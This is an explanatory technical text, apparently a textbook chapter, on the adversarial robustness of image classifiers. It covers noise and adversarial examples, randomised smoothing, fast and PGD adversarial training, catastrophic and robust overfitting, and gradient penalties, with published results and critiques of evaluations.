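Small noise adds too little to the loss, but errors under larger noise reveal something about how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a flat boundary at distance d from a picture, so that the errors fill a half-space on the far side. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below z, the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so

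d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23 from the original picture. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. Reducing the error rate moves the boundary slowly. Halving it to 0.5% increases the distance to 0.26, and a distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of about 3 in 10 million.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula with real CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the half-space prediction, including those for networks trained on noise. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

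The match suggests that adversarial examples can be explained without a strangely shaped decision boundary. A network that makes some errors in heavy noise should have errors about as close to the original inputs as those PGD finds. The pattern is not universal, though. In tests by Sutton and colleagues, noise changed the predicted class of far more CIFAR-10 images than a flat boundary allows.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. If the classifier's error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. But the theorem doesn't limit how far the original picture is from an error. A classifier could be correct everywhere within a distance of 1 of it and still make errors 5.5 away, where nearly all the noisy versions are. For original pictures, the link between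 the error rate in noise and the distance to an error is only an observed pattern, and Ford and colleagues report an exception. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks scored 78.2% in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

Kindermans and Staats (2022) distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary test errors in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using an artificial visual task with a known true boundary and nearly unlimited training data. Test errors lay mostly close to the true boundary, on pictures that people also find difficult, but adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when perturbations had to stay within the set of valid pictures, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. This fits the account of tilted boundaries, because noise supplies training examples in directions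 where the original data do not vary. Photographs are a harder case. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and in the same noise it correctly classified 99.9% of training pictures but 77.5% of test pictures.

### Natural corruptions and strong attacks

Random augmentation works best against changes that resemble it. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of corruptions, such as blur, fog and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. When they trained networks with noise, they drew the noise level σ at random between zero and an upper limit.

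| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 74.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.0% |

Training with moderate noise raised the average by five points but made fog and contrast changes much more harmful. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training but 19.4% with moderate noise. This is probably because a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint patterns, and fog or low contrast makes every pattern faint.

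Mixtures of augmentations avoid much of this damage. Siedel and colleagues combined random changes with computer-generated images and the textures of paintings and reached 93.54% on the same kind of corruption test.

Noise training is less effective against strong attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it gives some protection against small perturbations, but less than adversarial training. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters …* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures both in training and at prediction time. With perturbations of about 8/255, accuracy was 25.5% under a plain attack, compared with 0.2% for the same network without noise. Accuracy fell to 12.0% when the attack averaged its gradient over the noise, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the noise disrupting the attack's gradient estimates. Clean accuracy also dropped,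 from 74.5% to 68.5%.

### A claim for combined augmentations

In August 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, claimed that a combination of augmentations can make a network substantially robust without costly adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 results include these:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Natural distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.13% | 4.60% | 0.43% | 44.01% |
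| Random erasing | 92.07% | 5.59% | 0.80% | 44.95% |
| AugMix | 92.02% | 3.75% | 4.75% | 67.14% |
| CutMix | 90.55% | 23.43% | 4.89% | 43.41% |
| Mixup | 90.85% | 21.43% | 6.22% | 51.67% |
| Combined method | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 64.20% |

The results for individual methods agree with the theory. AugMix raised accuracy on distorted images by 23 points, but its accuracy under PGD was below 5%. Mixup and CutMix seemed to help against FGSM, but most of that protection disappeared under PGD.

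The combined method is only partly random because it uses a trained generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any picture. Wang and colleagues first train the generator to raise the loss of classifiers with random weights. They then freeze it and apply its perturbations to the training images, together with random erasing, AugMix and soft labels, which assign a small part of each label to the wrong classes. Without the generator, the same mixture scored 33.58% under PGD, which is already a large claim for random changes alone.

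These figures come from attacks that seem to have been too weak. Wang and colleagues used FGSM with and without a random start, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack on single pixels, but neither AutoAttack nor an attack designed for their method. Several of their results contain a warning sign that Athalye and colleagues described, a single-step attack that succeeds more often than an iterative one. For example:

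- On CIFAR-100, the combined method scored 30.46% under PGD but 19.50% under FGSM. If both attacks had the same limit, robust accuracy is at most 19.50%.
- An adversarially trained network, included for comparison, scored 68.00% under PGD but 48.95% under FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute the high PGD figure to training with the same attack, but this does not explain why a single step did more damage than ten.

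A ResNet-18 without the combined method kept 20.93% accuracy under PGD, although ordinarily trained networks normally fall to about zero. The main result, the combined method's accuracy under PGD, is also inconsistent. It is 48.83% in one table and 51.17% in another, although the clean and FGSM accuracies are identical in both.

Results with soft labels also call for caution. Combining soft labels with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image changes, raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.37% to 43.48%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a smoother decision boundary. However, soft labels may also make the gradient at the original image less informative, which would weaken the attack without moving the boundary. Their explanation might hold up under a stronger test, but these results do not establish it.

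### From noise to a proof

Brau and colleagues point out that a network trained with heavy augmentation may be hard to fool and still offer no way to prove it. Randomised smoothing provides a proof by using noise at prediction time as well as in training. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the picture.

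Suppose that the base classifier labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability pA, and that no other label has a probability above pB. Then the smoothed classifier answers "cat" for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof for two classes uses the half-space again. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all base classifiers that label a share pA of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most "cat" votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share after the shift is

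Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 leaves "cat" with at least 75% of the votes. Any other base classifier with the same pA does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works internally. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

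The vote turns pA, an average over noise, into a guarantee about the worst case. Training on noisy pictures improves pA, and therefore the guarantee. Such training is usually necessary, because a picture with this much noise looks nothing like an ordinary training image. In the example, the noise has a typical length of 27.7 on CIFAR-10, about 43 times the certified radius.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

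1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower limit for pA that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and set pB to 1 − pA.
4. If the lower limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The certificate therefore holds with 99.9% confidence. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for pA is 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ.

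### Certified accuracy and its cost

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Later methods pass each noisy picture through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. They can therefore use a classifier that was never trained on noisy pictures.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report certified accuracies for this approach on CIFAR-10. Their own method uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. They fine-tuned the classifier for their method but not for the fixed values of σ.

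| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Chosen for each picture | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

The zeros follow from the cap, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises the cap but hides more of the picture. Choosing σ for each picture balances these effects but does not improve results at every radius. On ImageNet, this approach certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 52.4%.

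In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved the classifier instead. The diffusion model misestimates some of the noise and returns slightly wrong pictures, so they fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as harmful as possible. They report certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. These figures come from only 500 and 100 test pictures respectively, so the ImageNet figure has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

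All these radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and the certificates are much weaker under an ℓ∞ limit. Covering every change within the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.75, and the best result in the table at that radius is 8.83%.

Certificates are also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. Sun and colleagues used a newer graphics card and only 10,000 copies of each picture, but the diffusion model made each copy slower to process. Standard smoothing took them 14.07 seconds per picture, or about 39 hours for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and their method took 22.58 seconds per picture.

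Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds but gave no answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker can also use a perturbation just inside the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie. The classifier then often gives no answer, even though the certificate rules out a wrong one.

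Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. They report stronger certificates than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation per image, without training on noise.

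## Training on worst-case inputs

Random augmentation lowers the average loss over many altered versions of an image, whereas adversarial training targets the worst version. At each step, the training algorithm attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to withstand the attack. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over θ: the average, over the data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ of size at most ε.

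In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training with this worst-case loss in place of the clean loss. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half under every permitted perturbation, so none of them can change the predicted label.

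### One training step

For an ℓ∞ limit, with K attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, the algorithm treats each batch of images like this:

```
δ ← random values between −ε and ε
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    clip δ to [−ε, ε], and x + δ to the valid pixel range
h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
θ ← θ − η · h
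```

The loop is the PGD attack, and the last two lines are an ordinary training step on the attacked images. With seven attack steps, each batch needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

The final update treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ is an exact maximiser, because the gradient at that δ then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, since ReLU units are not differentiable at zero and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

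### Why the attack must be repeated

Attacking the training set once and then training on the results would take less computation, but it can fail. In the earlier task with two input numbers, the most accurate classifier relies mainly on the second number, which averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. An attack of ℓ2 size 0.2 moves the second number by almost 0.2, which roughly swaps the two averages.

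A new classifier trained only on these altered points can still separate the classes with the second number, by reversing the sign of that number's weight. It scores 98.7% on the altered points and 9% on unaltered ones, because it has learned to infer the label from the perturbation. When the algorithm recomputes the attack at every step, the perturbation changes direction as soon as the weight changes sign, so neither sign works and the classifier has to rely mainly on the first number.

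Keeping the original points alongside the altered ones would also block this shortcut. But an image has thousands of input values, and a network can come to rely on other fragile patterns that the old perturbations did not alter.

Even a fresh attack is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. Suppose PGD finds a perturbation with a loss of 0.5 and misses one with a loss of 3. The training update lowers the first loss but may raise the second. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from many starting points, but they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. The maxima they found were far apart, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, so a network has to withstand many different harmful changes to the same image.

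For very small networks, an exact solver can check how often the attack misses an adversarial example. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) did this for an MNIST network trained with PGD at a limit of 0.3. At a limit of 0.1, the network's accuracy was 97.66% under PGD, and the solver proved an accuracy of at least 96.7% against any change within that limit, so the attack had missed at most about one image in a hundred. The solver could not finish in a reasonable time at the full limit of 0.3, and it could not handle networks for larger images.

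### The 2017 result

Adversarial training is older than PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples in 2014, but multi-step attacks later defeated such networks. Mądry and colleagues trained wide networks on PGD examples instead. Width mattered because some of the small networks they trained this way ended up giving every image the same label.

Their wide CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under their hardest PGD test. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack. Stronger attacks developed since then have lowered the original figure by less than two points, whereas many other defences of that period lost nearly all their robust accuracy. The remaining problem was the long training time, which was about 83 hours for the original code on the hardware Wong and colleagues used.

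### Training with a single attack step

The inner search takes most of that time. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, saves time because one backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. The algorithm updates both together, repeats this several times on the same batch, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch.

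Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM but started its single step from a random point within the limit. They call this fast adversarial training. They also shortened training for every method with a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255, against PGD attacks with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
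|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Free, 8 repeats per batch | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues report results in which PGD training with the same speed-ups is more than four points better than fast training, although they describe the two methods as equally effective. Fast training does save time, however. On ImageNet at 4/255, it took 12 hours and kept 30.18% accuracy under PGD, while free training took 52 hours and kept 31.08%.

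### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains some robustness during single-step training and then suddenly loses all of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded this in a ResNet-18 around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Measuring only FGSM accuracy would have made the network seem much more robust.

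FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the input gradient stays the same throughout the permitted range. Training can therefore lower the FGSM loss either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the starting image leads to a point where the loss is still low. The second outcome is called gradient masking. Once it occurs, the attack is so weak that the network is in effect training on clean images.

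Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. They also produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplified faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the problem to particular filters in deep networks.

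*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In this comparison, the trigger is the perturbation from the training attack, much as the perturbation revealed the label in the two-number task.

### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes every value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by restricting PGD to changes of exactly ε during training. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so greater variety does not explain why a random start helps.

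They argue that a random start simply makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random point has about the same ℓ2 length as a change of 7/255 to every value, and over a shorter distance the loss is closer to linear. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness scored 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. (Both runs used early stopping.)

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that randomness helps a network recover after a collapse has begun. Networks trained using FGSM without a random start also stayed robust when the algorithm switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. The two explanations are compatible, and training succeeded without randomness in both sets of experiments.

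A random start also delays the collapse without reliably preventing it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest perturbation limit at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was zero at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger limits. On ImageNet, however, they saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM.

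### GradAlign and newer remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)),

where η is here a random change within the limit. The penalty is small when the gradient points the same way at both places, which is the condition under which FGSM works. It prevented collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs. Because the algorithm has to differentiate a gradient, training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

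RobustBench lists free training at 41.47%, fast training at 43.21% and GradAlign at 43.93%, all close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison isn't fair, because the fast and GradAlign entries use a much smaller network than the other two.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, provide a fairer comparison. They trained the same ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method and kept the version that did best under PGD on held-out images. This selection explains why plain FGSM does not score zero. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

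| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 |

LIET tries to prevent collapse by removing label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. However, these methods surpass only the PGD version without weight averaging, a technique that keeps a running average of the network's weights. Pan and Yao used averaging for the single-step methods, so the right comparison is PGD with averaging (the second row), which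 is still slightly ahead but takes more than twice as much computation. NuAT's result also doesn't carry over to the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, where it scored 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET and 26.90% for PGD with averaging.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) studied the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Within one interval, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along this path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to reverse the change.

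Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Combined with a new single-step method, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took about half as long as PGD training.

The evidence for the reset is thin because it comes from only four runs. None collapsed, but the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset never triggered in three of these runs, whereas two of four runs without it had collapsed, so part of the improvement must be luck. The fourth run does support the method, since it began to collapse, recovered after resets, and finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the same run ended at 7.94% because the average had already deteriorated by the time of the reset. The reset also cannot prevent collapse in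 plain FGSM training, where the average collapses along with the weights.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training, including PGD training, for too long reduces robust accuracy on test images, which they call robust overfitting. Robust test accuracy rises briefly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Ordinary training can usually continue indefinitely without harming test accuracy. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the best point in training and at the end.

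| Test images | ℓ∞ limit | Best | End | ℓ2 limit | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network on held-out images during training and keeping the version that does best on them. Using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, Rice and colleagues selected a ResNet-18 with 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% they would have got by choosing the best version on the test set itself.

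Other standard remedies did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, finished at 51.2% robust accuracy, mixup at 50.9%, and a penalty on the squared size of the weights at 44.8%. Combining these methods with early stopping was little better than early stopping alone, and only extra images clearly helped. Larger networks were more robust overall but still lost accuracy towards the end of training.

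This finding changed how researchers judged newer algorithms. TRADES, a variant that penalises changes in the output, had reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large advance. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and against the same attack, so much of the apparent progress had come from stopping at a good time.

Robust and catastrophic overfitting seem to be separate problems. Robust overfitting is gradual and also affects multi-step training. GradAlign prevents the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting but did not stop the slow decline of robust overfitting. However, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that in both cases the network stops using features that several classes share. Robustness falls as these features are lost, but that does not establish which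 causes the other.

### Augmentation with weight averaging

Robust overfitting looks like a problem that data augmentation should solve, yet Rice and colleagues and two other teams found little benefit beyond the usual random crops. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the missing ingredient was weight averaging. After each training step, the algorithm updates a second set of weights,

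θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ,

and engineers use θ′ for testing. The average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of one design with TRADES at a limit of 8/255, and tested them with a combination of attacks similar to AutoAttack:

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
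| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix was slightly worse than random crops without weight averaging but three points better with it. Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing versions of the same network from different moments in training. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training, but the versions fail on different images. On 10,000 images, each of three versions made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging their weights works roughly like letting them vote. With random crops, the later versions are worse, so including them in the average helps less.

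This explanation has some support. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks, without averaging their weights, raised accuracy by 3.82 points to 56.35%.

The kind of augmentation also matters. Mixup gained only 0.91 points over random crops, even with weight averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending two images destroys fine local detail, which CutMix preserves inside each patch. The benefit of CutMix depends on the network. In a ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. In most larger networks, it raised both.

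Augmentation without adversarial training gives much less robustness than adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested ten existing augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10 in 2025. Under plain PGD, the best had an accuracy of 13.73%, and DiffuseMix, which uses a diffusion model to alter the pictures, had 3.77%. In tests by Rebuffi and colleagues, adversarial training without augmentation reached 49.74% against stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues report a higher figure for their own method, but it has not been tested against AutoAttack.

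### Other norms, larger changes and natural corruptions

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for the perturbations it includes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 allow some of the same changes, but not all. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change 256 values by 8 brightness steps each, which the ℓ∞ limit also permits. The attacker can instead change 64 values by 16 steps each, or one value by 128 steps, but training under the ℓ∞ limit does not include changes this large.

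How much this matters depends on how the network spreads its weights. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 shifts the score of the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.02 by 1.93, and it shifts the score of a classifier with a single weight of 61.44 and zeros elsewhere by the same amount. For equal margins, the two are therefore equally robust to this attack. An ℓ2 attack of 128/255 shifts the first score by 0.56 and the second by 30.8. Training against the ℓ∞ attack alone does not favour the first classifier. The difference is less extreme in real networks, but it is large enough that the rankings by Scionis and colleagues change from one norm to the other.

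Mądry and colleagues reported better results for their MNIST network, which they trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. It stayed fairly accurate under ℓ2 attacks of size 4.5. An attack of that size can switch 20 pixels fully from black to white, and they note that some of the altered digits could confuse a person. They used only PGD for this test, so the attack may have been too weak.

Robustness also drops when input changes are larger than those used in training. The MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained with PGD at a limit of 0.3 kept 97.66% accuracy against changes of up to 0.1 and 89.90% against changes up to 0.3. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy on MNIST drop sharply just beyond 0.3. Engineers can train for a larger limit, but the task becomes harder. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used PGD training on CIFAR-10 and got 50.48% accuracy when they trained and tested at a limit of 8/255,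 and 30.65% at 16/255.

Adversarial training helps with some natural corruptions and hurts with others. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ford and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 4.6 points but lowered it by more than 15 points for fog and for altered contrast. It can also lower accuracy on noise that exceeds the trained limit. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, did worse than an ordinary network on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, which moves about a third of the pixels by more than that limit before clipping.

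## Penalties on gradients and on changes in the output

Adversarial training is slow because the algorithm has to attack every batch of images before learning from it. If a formula gave the loss after the worst perturbation, the algorithm could minimise that formula and skip the attack. An exact formula exists for linear classifiers, but only approximations exist for deep networks. Researchers have tried several penalties to keep the approximation error small.

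### The worst case for a linear classifier

Suppose that a linear classifier separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of the score w·x + b. The margin is m = y(w·x + b), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), falls as the margin grows. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers the margin most. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that under an ℓ∞ limit it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which makes the worst-case loss

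log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

If each input coordinate can change by at most ε, adversarial training of a linear classifier with weights w is the same as ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. If a different norm limits the change, the dual of that norm replaces the ℓ₁ norm.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier penalises large weights, as weight decay does, but it applies the penalty inside the loss by subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from each picture's margin. Weight decay, a common regulariser, adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ or, more often, of ‖w‖₂² to the loss itself. For the earlier classifier, with 3,072 weights of ±0.02 and a limit of 8/255, ε‖w‖₁ is 1.93. This reduces a margin of 3 to 1.07, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.29. A margin of 10 falls to 8.07, and the loss stays close to zero. Adversarial training therefore stops shrinking the weights once the margins are large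 enough, while weight decay keeps shrinking them. If the classifier cannot fit the data, the margins stay small and adversarial training makes the fit worse.

The usual form of weight decay also uses the wrong norm for an ℓ∞ attack. It penalises a classifier with a single weight of 1.11 and zeros elsewhere as much as the one with 3,072 small weights, because both have the same ‖w‖₂². An attack of 8/255 shifts the first classifier's score by 0.035 and the second's by 1.93.

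### Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing

In deep networks, weight decay is an even poorer substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on MNIST using adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they instead penalised the ℓ1 norm of the first layer's weights, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but brought no benefit. The penalty overestimates the harm from a perturbation because it counts the worst case for each unit separately, and a single perturbation can rarely be the worst case for all units at once.

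Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Goodfellow and colleagues report that neither dropout nor averaging several models makes a network significantly less vulnerable. Training on FGSM images lowered the error rate of their maxout networks on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Label smoothing changes the targets. With ten classes, the target might be 0.91 instead of 1 for the correct class, and 0.01 instead of 0 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct score is ln(0.91/0.01), or 4.5, above the others, so training does not push the margin beyond that. The smoothed targets do not limit how fast the scores change as the picture changes, so a margin of 4.5 gives no protection if a permitted perturbation can shift it by 20.

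Few strong tests have examined label smoothing alone. Wang and colleagues saw large gains from soft labels under FGSM, but the gains could have come from a less informative gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues train Swin transformers with a recipe that includes weight decay, label smoothing and mixup, and their ordinarily trained Swin network still fell to 0% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 1/255.

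### Penalising the input gradient

A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to a given picture the input gradient g can take its place. Since the largest first-order change in the loss is ε times the dual norm of g, an ℓ∞ limit gives

worst-case loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁.

The right-hand side depends only on the unaltered image, so training can minimise it without running an attack. Small random noise also acts as a gradient penalty, but a far weaker one.

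To minimise the penalty, the algorithm has to know how the gradient's size depends on the weights. Drucker and LeCun worked out a method in the early 1990s, called double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the input to obtain g, and keep a record of every operation.
3. Add the penalty on the size of g to the loss.
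4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, working back through the operations of both earlier steps.

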